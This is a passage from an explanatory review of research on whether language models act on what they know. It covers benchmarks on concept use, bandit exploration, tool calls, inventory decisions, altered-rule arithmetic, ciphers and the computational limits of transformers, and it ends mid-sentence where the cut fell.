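Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They answer the worry that the tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but those examples don't show how often people would go wrong. The missing comparison matters most for psychology, and less for a task such as completing a rhyme. For the psychology tasks, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label the biases in them. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a post about a bad relationship shows the sunk cost fallacy. If people who define the fallacy well would disagree with the experts' labels a quarter of the time, an error rate of 28% is unremarkable.

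A correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding. Many teachers would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before they believed that the student understood it. To address this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass. They then checked whether it got all ten further questions right, and found that the added requirement helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a harsh standard. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would meet it in only 35% of attempts.

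Another of their tests needs no human labels. Each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and was asked in a separate query whether the text was an example. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. Unlike GPT-4o, o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with about 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't one. But R1 was no better than V3 at generating examples and was worse at editing them, with a potemkin rate of 0.52 on editing compared with V3's 0.36. A model can apparently become more consistent without becoming better at using the concepts it has defined.

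No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models. The paper's argument about exams doesn't depend on how recent the models are, but we can't assume its error rates describe models in late 2026.

### Stating the right move and making another

A definition is general, so a model still has to work out how it applies to a particular case. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested something closer to action by having a model write down a rule, work out which choice followed from it in the case at hand, and then choose.

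Their setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces a row of buttons and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Each button pays a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. On each press, the player can choose the button that has paid best so far, to earn money now, or try a less familiar one that might turn out to be better.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, handles this by giving each button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

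score = mean reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as n grows. Suppose that after 20 presses button A has averaged 0.6 over 15 presses and button B has averaged 0.4 over 5. Since 2 ln 20 is about 5.99, the scores are:

- A: 0.6 + √(5.99/15) = 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23
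- B: 0.4 + √(5.99/5) = 0.4 + 1.09 = 1.49

UCB picks B, while a greedy player would pick A because it has the higher average. If B kept returning 0.4, UCB would press it four times and then go back to A. UCB starts by trying every button once, because an unpressed button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite score.

Schmied and colleagues gave Google's open model Gemma 2 27B 64 such problems. At each step it had to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if its highest-scoring button was also the highest by the true formula, since the model was poor at logarithms and square roots. By their count, 87% of the rationales were correct, and yet when the rationale was correct the model made the greedy choice 64% of the time. The conference version by Schmied and colleagues breaks this down as percentages of all decisions:

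| Rationale | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The top row actually adds up to 90.3, not 87, and 58.1 out of 90.3 is the 64%.

These figures also give a real likelihood ratio to compare with the invented one. The rationale was correct in 97% of the cases where the model chose optimally (21.6 out of 22.2) and in 88% of the cases where it didn't (68.7 out of 77.9), a ratio of 1.10. Learning that the model had calculated the right scores would raise our estimate of the chance that it would choose optimally from 22% to 24%.

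Gemma's error was mostly that it didn't try new buttons, which is a little different from choosing A over B. Schmied and colleagues call a choice greedy if it has the highest UCB score among the buttons already tried, but they count it as optimal if it also has the highest score overall. A greedy mistake in their sense can therefore happen only while the model has never pressed the best-scoring button.

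In a sample answer printed in the paper, Gemma gives the untried buttons an infinite score, adds that it will explore them later, and then names green as the button with the highest score. It also miscalculates a blue button's score as 1.17, when it should be about 1.58. It is debatable whether the model knew the right choice here. Its calculations implied that it should press an untried button, but it stated green as its conclusion and pressed green. That looks more like a slip in the last step of the reasoning than a failure to act on a conclusion.

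Greedy play can sometimes work well. With only 50 presses and 20 buttons, exploring uses up much of the game, and Gemma 2 9B and 27B lost less than UCB did over that short run. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) found that models trained to imitate UCB came to outperform it by exploiting good options more. But in the test with written rationales, Gemma was told to follow UCB, so it failed to carry out the procedure when it skipped the untried buttons, regardless of the effect on its reward.

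### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning, pressed a button and received the reward, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to high rewards. Both versions lost less reward after training. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2B version tried rose by 12 percentage points, and it became less likely to repeat the action that appeared most often in its prompt. Adding an extra reward during training for trying a new button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

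Reinforcement learning also helped the 2B version at noughts and crosses. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The trained model's average dropped to 0.45 when the prompt didn't list the legal moves.

Schmied and colleagues describe all this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap on the 27B version and did this training on the smaller ones. Still, another of their results points to the same weakness. When they made the 27B version, without this training, press every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB. It could choose sensibly among buttons it had information about, and its main weakness was that it didn't collect enough of that information on its own.

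### A gap that shrinks and moves

Gemma 2 is old and fairly weak by 2026 standards, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the knowing-doing gap as a current problem. It describes models that write a correct algorithm in Python and then fail to follow it themselves. Direct measurements on newer models are more mixed.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks where the models could call outside tools, such as a weather service. They first asked each model which tools a task needed, without letting it act. Separately, they let it do the task and recorded which tools it called. They measured the gap between knowing and acting as the percentage of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage where it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

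On the 310 tasks that can't be done without tools, the "instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had a gap of 42.6 points (43.9 minus 1.3). The "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it acts, had a gap of 2.0 points (4.3 minus 2.4). The smaller gap reflects a real improvement, because the share of tasks on which the model both judged and acted correctly rose from 53% to 92%. But extended reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length, and its gap on the same tasks was 44.5 points.

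A small gap between a model's judgement and its action can also be a bad sign. On mixed tasks, where some parts need a tool and others don't, GPT-4o had a gap of zero. It got both the judgement and the action wrong on 89% of these tasks, so there were few correct judgements for its actions to contradict. GPT-5.5 judged the tasks much better, so its actions had far more opportunity to contradict its judgements, and they did on 57% of the tasks.

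Some of these mismatches are harmless. When no tool was needed, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified this but called one anyway on 42% of the tasks, and it still solved 96% of them. An unnecessary lookup wastes time and money, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have answered without it.

Doctors may have good reason not to act on what they know, because they may not be sure enough. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models making decisions about cancer treatment had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The most cautious models had the highest rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, largely because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. Recommending a further consultation counts as not committing, though in some of these cases it may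 have been right.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the gap between a network's beliefs and its actions, partly from its activations. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's belief about its position from its activations, and the value it assigned to each position from its moves. They defined the gap as the value the model lost by not making the best move according to those two estimates. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first.

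The size of this change is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. They matched only 29% of its moves without reasoning and 45% with it, while random guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the wrong predictions may come from a mistaken assumption about what the model was trying to do. Three cases are more informative, though they are only illustrations. In each, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

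### Putting a price on the gap

Counting mismatches gives a pointless web search the same weight as a ruinous order. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) measure how much money a model loses by making poor use of the information it has. The model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can arise, including a congested port, a failing supplier and a closed canal, but the model is shown only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it places an order and must write down its reasons. A second language model identifies which problems the reasons mention.

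High costs alone wouldn't show whether the model had missed a problem or had noticed it and responded badly. Comparing it with a player who can see the hidden problems wouldn't help either, since such a player has better information as well as better judgement. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference player, which they call a fair oracle, that gets the same weekly figures as the model. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever of a short list of actions is cheapest on average. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the symptoms. The score is

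skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle)

so the simple rule scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. In one of the 50 scenarios, the simple rule cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26, which means that it saved about a quarter of what good use of the symptoms would have saved.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill | Diagnosed weeks that ended in a shortage |
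|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The four models detected problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that doesn't detect problems at all. (The second column doesn't count false alarms, so a model that reported every possible problem would also score well there.) The last column gives the share of weeks in which the model had correctly identified a problem and still ran out of stock. It is a poor measure of inaction, since every model ran out of stock less often when it had missed a problem than when it had identified one, probably because the easiest problems to detect are also the most severe.

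The written reasons show two opposite errors. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but still counted on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind that port. It stopped ordering by sea and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week.

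Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in deciding what to do, not in understanding the situation. Their results support this as far as diagnosis goes, but a model can recognize that a port is congested without knowing how much to order. Gemma had calculated scores that favored a particular button, whereas these models had only named the problem. As Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, the oracle also has an advantage because it knows the exact probability that congestion will last another week, while the models get only a description in words. Giving the models the same probabilities would show how much of the lost money comes from bad decisions and how much from not knowing the odds.

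## How to rule out recall when a model gets the right answer

A right answer is evidence of execution only if a system relying on recall would probably have got it wrong. Such a system would probably get 27 + 62 right, because the sum is short and common. A tester can change the numbers, change the rule, make up a new procedure, or pick inputs on which a suspected shortcut fails. Roughly speaking, each of these tests makes recall a less likely explanation for a right answer than the one before it, but any of them can mislead.

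### When the test is in the training data

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A text search finds exact copies but can miss a reworded question, or a program that does the same thing as one in the training data but has different variable names and a different loop. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes software agents that look for this second kind of copying by comparing how a training function behaves with how the model's version behaves. The agents also get a version from a reference model, which is a useful control because some functions are so simple that almost anyone would write them the same way.

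Published tests can become training data. Sums in base nine were an unusual test in 2023, but a model trained in 2026 may have learned from many papers about them.

### New numbers in a known problem

A correct answer on new numbers rules out recall of one particular item. This proves little for two-digit sums, which a network can store, but it is more useful for long sums and computer programs.

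*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models on 371 existing programs, mostly solutions to hard contest problems. The researchers prepared inputs for each program and asked models for the output without letting them run any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning at length, was right on 93.0% of the inputs that needed a shorter run and 77.0% of those that needed a longer one. For the longer runs, the researchers also asked for the values of certain variables partway through, and the model got 65.5% of those right. Asking for intermediate values is a stricter test, because a model that recognises a contest problem may reach the final output by a method other than the program's. These questions also required a different answer format, which may account for part of the drop.

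A correct answer about a long run doesn't show that the model carried out every step. One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates two counters and a running total at each character. When the string is "01" repeated 501 times, the total is 251,502 after 1,002 rounds. But the total after *m* repeats is always m² + m, so a model that found this pattern early could multiply 501 by 502 and skip the remaining rounds. An irregular string would have prevented this shortcut, which is neither recall nor a run of the program.

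### Changed rules

Changing the rules of a problem makes a memorized answer to the original version wrong. In base nine, for example, the digits go from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 27 + 62, the units add up to nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. A model that recalls the base-ten sum answers 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

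Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used sums like this among 11 tasks with altered rules. Other tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts list positions from one. These are the results for GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base:

| Base | Right when answering directly | Right when told to think step by step | Comprehension check |
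|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

The last column is a control for whether the model understood the base. A model that fails in base nine may not have understood what base nine is, so the researchers described the base in the same words and asked which number comes next. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 got 90% of these right. Even if every misunderstanding led to a wrong sum, misunderstandings would explain only about 10 points of a 60-point drop. Google's PaLM-2 passed only 53.5% of the checks, so its score of 2.2% on the sums is much weaker evidence about whether it could add.

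The sums must also have different answers in base nine and base ten. About a quarter of two-digit sums in base nine have the same answer in base ten, such as 21 + 34 = 55, and a model that ignored the instruction to use base nine would get those right. Wu and colleagues' sample can't have contained many of them, because an early version of Claude that scored 99.8% in base ten scored 0.2% in base nine.

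GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. A general method of carrying should work as well in base 9 as in base 8.

But a model could get a right answer in base nine without carrying at nine. To add the base-nine numbers 27 and 62, it could convert them to 25 and 56 in base ten, recall that their sum is 81, and convert that back to 100 in base nine. It would then have used a real procedure, but not the one the tester had in mind.

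Some altered-rule tests require a model to infer something hidden as well as follow a rule. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the base-nine task doesn't, because it states the changed condition outright. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 68.6% when it had to infer something hidden and 93.1% when it didn't. A tester who mixes the two kinds of problem can mistake poor inference for reliance on recall.

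Later models have had similar trouble. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes problems in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 makes 20. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In the example given, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual order.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic in base ten and base seven, with numbers of up to ten digits. The base-seven prompts stated the carrying rule. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once in 32 attempts, but an average of 40% of the base-seven multiplication problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the unfamiliar base can explain only part of that difference.

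### What a partial success means

GPT-4's 38.6% in base nine could come from a sound method applied with frequent errors, a method that works only for some sums, or a few memorized sums. Wu and colleagues treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. GPT-4's score in base nine rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Sixteen examples can't supply the answers to 1,000 different sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to use a method once the prompt demonstrated it. It still did worse than in base ten, where it scored 99.9% with 16 examples.

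Repeated attempts can help distinguish recall from guessing and from an unreliable method. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 4 of 50 three-digit additions in base seven on its first attempt and 49 of the 50 within 32 attempts. If it had stored the answers to 8% of the sums and could do nothing with the rest, further attempts would hardly have helped. If it had an 8% chance of solving each sum on each attempt, 32 independent attempts would solve about 93% of them. Random guessing doesn't explain the result either, since 32 guesses among roughly 600 possible answers would include the right one about 5% of the time. The model seems to have had a very unreliable method, which we could not have inferred from its first-attempt score alone.

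People would probably do worse in base nine as well. An adult who adds in columns remembers that 7 + 5 is 12 rather than working it out. In base nine, 36 of the 81 sums of two digits look different from what she remembers, so she has to work them out, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely. A drop in base nine therefore shows that the usual performance depended partly on memory, but that is also true of people who can add well. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time. They did not test this, and without human results for comparison, it is hard to know how large a drop would count against a model.

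### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "hello" into "uryyb", and a shift of 2 turns it into "jgnnq". The procedure is the same for both, but people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that this makes a good test because a model that moved through the alphabet one letter at a time would do worse with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2, while a model that relied on familiar examples would do better.

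*Embers of Autoregression* (Thomas McCoy and co-workers, 2023) compared these two shifts. GPT-4 decoded the common one, 13, more accurately, even after controlling for message length and probability. But 13 is exactly half the alphabet, so a model that shifts letters the wrong way still gets the right message, while the same mistake with a shift of 2 produces nonsense. Some of the difference may therefore not come from how often the model had seen each cipher.

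In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They compared shifts of 13 and 12, which need almost the same number of steps. o1 did about equally well on both when the hidden message was a highly probable sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was less probable. Accuracy also ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Strict letter-by-letter decoding would work equally well for any message, so o1 probably relied partly on guessing likely sentences. To rule this out, a tester should use improbable sentences or random words as the hidden message.

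High scores can hide an effect of familiarity. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time. It was right 99.9% of the time on the much rarer task of using the second letters, but it needed far more reasoning tokens, much as an adult has to work harder in base nine than in base ten.

### Freshly generated procedures

Base nine and shift ciphers are both on the web. A procedure that a computer has put together at random almost certainly isn't. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave models two numbers and a list of steps, each of which combines two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Here is one of their procedures, with 6 and 3 as the starting numbers:

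1. Add the two numbers: 6 + 3 = 9.
2. Subtract the second number from the result of step 1: 9 − 3 = 6.
3. Divide that by the second number: 6 / 3 = 2.
4. Multiply that by the result of step 1: 2 × 9 = 18.
5. Subtract the result of step 2: 18 − 6 = 12.

The rules allow about 737,000 different five-step procedures, not counting the choice of starting numbers. A model may still remember that 2 × 9 is 18, but it has to work out which values to combine and in what order. But random procedures can contain accidental shortcuts. In one such procedure, step 2 undoes step 1 and always gives back the first number.

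Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 63% on five-step procedures and was much lower on long ones. That average includes small models that failed nearly everywhere, so it doesn't measure a leading model's ability.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined new programs with changed rules. The programs came from people, a language model's translations, and a fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid programs. Models received the formal rules of a small programming language, altered in one of two ways. In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. In the other, unfamiliar symbols from the old Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual ones. A model that fails only when symbols swap meanings is probably falling back on the old meanings, while one that fails on both versions may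 have trouble with anything unfamiliar.

The best accuracy under the ordinary rules was about 90%. As the rules changed and the programs became more complicated, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. The fuzzer's programs had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written ones, so failures on them may be due more to length than to novelty.

Low scores on new programs can also come from how researchers choose the programs. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly predicted the printed trace of only 5.6% of 1,050 programs. But the researchers had kept only the 75 programs in each of 14 languages that were hardest for two smaller models. They also describe the programs as held out, meaning excluded from their own training data, but another company's model may well have trained on the same public files.

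### Sums that break a shortcut

Random tests can miss a shortcut that nearly always works. Column addition starts at the right, but a language model writes its answer from the left, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in that column add up to ten or more, there will be a carry, and if they add up to eight or less, there won't be. If they add up to nine, the carry depends on the column after that, which the model doesn't use, so its answer may be wrong.

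They tested this with 100 sums of each kind, and the models had to answer without writing any steps. The percentages show how often the first digit of the answer was right:

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
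| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are where the shortcut would cause them, but there are too few for the shortcut alone to explain the results. Guessing would give 50% in each of the last two rows. A model that tended to guess "carry" would do better on one row and worse on the other, but its two scores would still add up to about 100%. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma 2 9B's to 174%, so both models must be getting some information from the units digits as well.

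The shortcut would be hard to notice on random sums. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. Nine is the most common total, since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to it. The figure for random digits is therefore 95%, which is still high enough that a model using the shortcut could seem to add competently with a few slips.

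Where errors occur also depends on how a model writes numbers. Llama 3 writes three digits at a time and made almost no mistakes on three-digit sums. In six-digit sums, it has trouble with the thousands digit, which is the last digit of the first group of three. The 70B version got that digit right 79% of the time when there were no carries, but only 48% of the time in sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry from the tens makes the hundreds carry too. The same shortcut would explain both results, but a tester who tried only three-digit sums on Llama would have missed it.

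A long chain of carries makes the test harsher. In 55,555 + 44,445 = 100,000, the units make ten and every other column makes nine, so the carry runs all the way to the front. Only about one random five-digit sum in 22,000 does this. The wrong answers are informative too:

- A model that drops every carry answers 99,990.
- A model that looks one column ahead, and assumes no carry when it can't tell, answers 99,900.
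- A model that looks one column ahead and assumes a carry when it can't tell answers 100,000, which is right by luck.

The tester can catch the lucky model by asking it to add 55,555 and 44,444, because it answers 100,009 instead of 99,999. Other carry chains, such as 36,482 + 63,518, guard against a model that has memorised the famous examples. All such tests can only target shortcuts that somebody has thought of, so a model that passes every carry chain may still be using a different one.

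### A score sheet

Three hypothetical systems do addition in different ways. The recaller has a table of two-digit sums in base ten. The shortcut user follows instructions correctly, except that it looks only one column ahead and assumes no carry when that column doesn't determine whether there is one. The executor performs every step.

| Input | Right answer | Recaller | Shortcut user | Executor |
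|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers: 4,183 + 2,564 | 6,747 | No stored answer | 6,747 | 6,747 |
| Changed rule: 27 + 35 in base nine | 63 | 62 | 63 | 63 |
| New procedure: the five steps above, starting with 8 and 4 | 16 | No stored answer | 16 | 16 |
| Carry chain: 55,555 + 44,445 | 100,000 | No stored answer | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The sheet uses 27 + 35 instead of 27 + 62 because 27 + 62 produces a carry chain in base nine. The 2 and 6 in the left-hand column make eight, one short of a carry, so the carry from the right-hand column causes another. The shortcut user would get this sum wrong even if it had understood the new rule.

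A language model with no stored answer will usually write some number anyway, and most models mix the three systems. Each row therefore needs many items, and the tester should compare the wrong answers as well as the scores. If a model gets 70% of the base-nine sums right and nearly all its errors are the base-ten answers, it is probably falling back on recall. If its errors are scattered, it is more likely making slips in a method. A model that wrote out each column of digits before answering, or sent the sums to a calculator, would get the same results as the executor.

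## Where the steps are run: a single pass, written steps or an outside tool

When a language model gives the right product of two numbers, such as 43 × 78 = 3,354, the multiplication may have happened inside the network, in text the model wrote for itself, or in a program it called. Anyone who claims that a model can't multiply should therefore say which of these they mean.

If a model has to answer at once, it must do the work in a forward pass. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), however long the multiplication is. If the prompt ends with "43 × 78 =", a model that writes three digits at a time has to produce "335" in one pass and "4" in the next. The first pass already needs nearly the whole calculation, because the leading digits depend on all four partial products (2,800, 320, 210 and 24).

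If the model can write steps, it might work out 43 × 78 by writing 43 × 70 = 3,010, then 43 × 8 = 344, then 3,010 + 344 = 3,354. Each new pass starts at the first layer, but the model can use the results it has already written. In the last step, it only has to add two numbers.

If the model has a tool for running code, it can write `print(43 * 78)`. The software around the model passes this line to an interpreter, a program that runs code, and adds the output to the text. The model then copies 3,354 into its answer. It had to choose the operation and the numbers, but not compute any partial products.

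Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gave longer multiplications to three models from 2024 and 2025. In one condition the models had to answer directly, and in another they followed Zhang's written plan for splitting the numbers by place value.

| Model | 5 digits, direct | 5 digits, written steps | 10 digits, direct | 10 digits, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
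| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Without these restrictions, the models sent such problems to a tool and got them right. So "Claude Sonnet 4 can multiply five-digit numbers" is mostly false when the model answers directly, but true when it writes out the steps or uses a tool. Written steps don't guarantee a correct answer, though. On the ten-digit problems, Claude and Gemini got at least 95% of the individual steps right but added up the results wrongly every time.

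A newer model shows a similar effect. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 3 on basic number tasks at minimal and high reasoning settings. The high setting raised accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0% but used about 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%, perhaps because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

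### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Computer scientists study limits of this kind with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes a string of bits and passes them through gates until it outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each uses the output of the one before.

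The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of these gates whose depth stays below a fixed limit as the input length n grows, and whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In other words, many simple parts working side by side can solve these problems in a few rounds.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which also do many computations in parallel over a fixed number of rounds. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at each position. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly can't solve any problem outside TC⁰.

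The proof allows the network's width to grow as a power of n and the precision of its internal numbers to grow with log n. It covers numbers with a fixed decimal point, and Li and colleagues leave the question open for floating-point numbers. If the precision stays constant, the network also can't solve anything that needs MAJORITY gates, and on long enough inputs it can't even tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

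Column addition is in TC⁰, even though each carry seems to wait for the one before. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to nine. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once. Multiplication and division are in TC⁰ too.

Following a long list of shuffles of five cups is probably outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most specialists believe, no transformer of this kind can do it in one pass for lists of every length. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the problem. The models learned it with written steps, but without them their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. They also trained models to output every intermediate result without reading the earlier ones back. This didn't work well, so the benefit came from reading the results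 and not just from having more to learn from.

Their main theorem is that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate at a time. Suppose the circuit computes "B and not A", with A = 0 and B = 1. The model first writes 1, the value of "not A". In the next pass, attention fetches this 1 and the value of B, the feed-forward part combines them, and the model writes the circuit's output, 1. Because each result goes back into the text, the depth of the network no longer limits the depth of the circuit.

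This theorem needs only constant precision and a width that grows with log n. But it allows different weights for each input length, and the proof stores the circuit's wiring in those weights. The number of steps also has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that steps add little power when their number is proportional to log n and more when it is proportional to n.

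We can't tell from either theorem whether a particular model can multiply ten-digit numbers. The limit applies to inputs of unbounded length, and a wide enough network could in principle store the answers for any fixed length. The positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### Universal computation before training

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove that an actual language model can imitate a universal Turing machine if the model's output keeps going back in as input. A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any algorithm, given enough time and memory.

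They do this with a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks them up in a table of rules, writes one or two new symbols at the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules is universal. Lewandowski and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that makes Meta's Llama 4 follow all 1,857 rules. With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same output for the same pair of symbols, so its errors can't build up however long the computation runs.

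Next they tried networks with random, untrained weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained only an encoder and a decoder, which translate between the Lag system's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Above a certain size, these networks also followed all the rules.

In both cases, the model gets help from outside: the string can grow without limit, and ordinary software moves along it and feeds the model two symbols at a time. For the random networks, the trained encoder and decoder also account for part of the result.

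Multiplying 43 by 78 this way is possible but impractical. Someone would have to write multiplication as a program for a tiny Turing machine, translate it into the 249 symbols and run the model for a very long time. An untrained network is also universal in this sense, but it would answer "43 × 78 =" with gibberish. If models that can multiply on request and models that can't are equally universal, the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that a model is universal should not change anyone's estimate of whether it can multiply on request.

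Lewandowski and colleagues say the untrained network lacks programmability, the ease of getting a system to do a desired computation. For a language model, this means the ease of finding a suitable prompt. On their account, training makes the network's existing computational power accessible in ordinary language but doesn't add to it. They conclude that a model's reasoning failures come from the prompt, not from an inherent limit on what the model can compute.

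That conclusion is correct about a model with unlimited text and the best possible prompt, but accepting it would mean excusing every failure. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how programmable it is for the task. A plain request may be enough, but GPT-4 needed worked examples to do well at sums in base nine, and Llama 4 needed an automated search that repeatedly reported which rules the model had got wrong.

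### The argument that transformers can't execute

Zhang comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, starting from a well-known mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained correctly that you line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit. It even used 9.11 and 9.9 as its example and got the comparison right. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that neither larger models nor better prompts will cure it, for three reasons:

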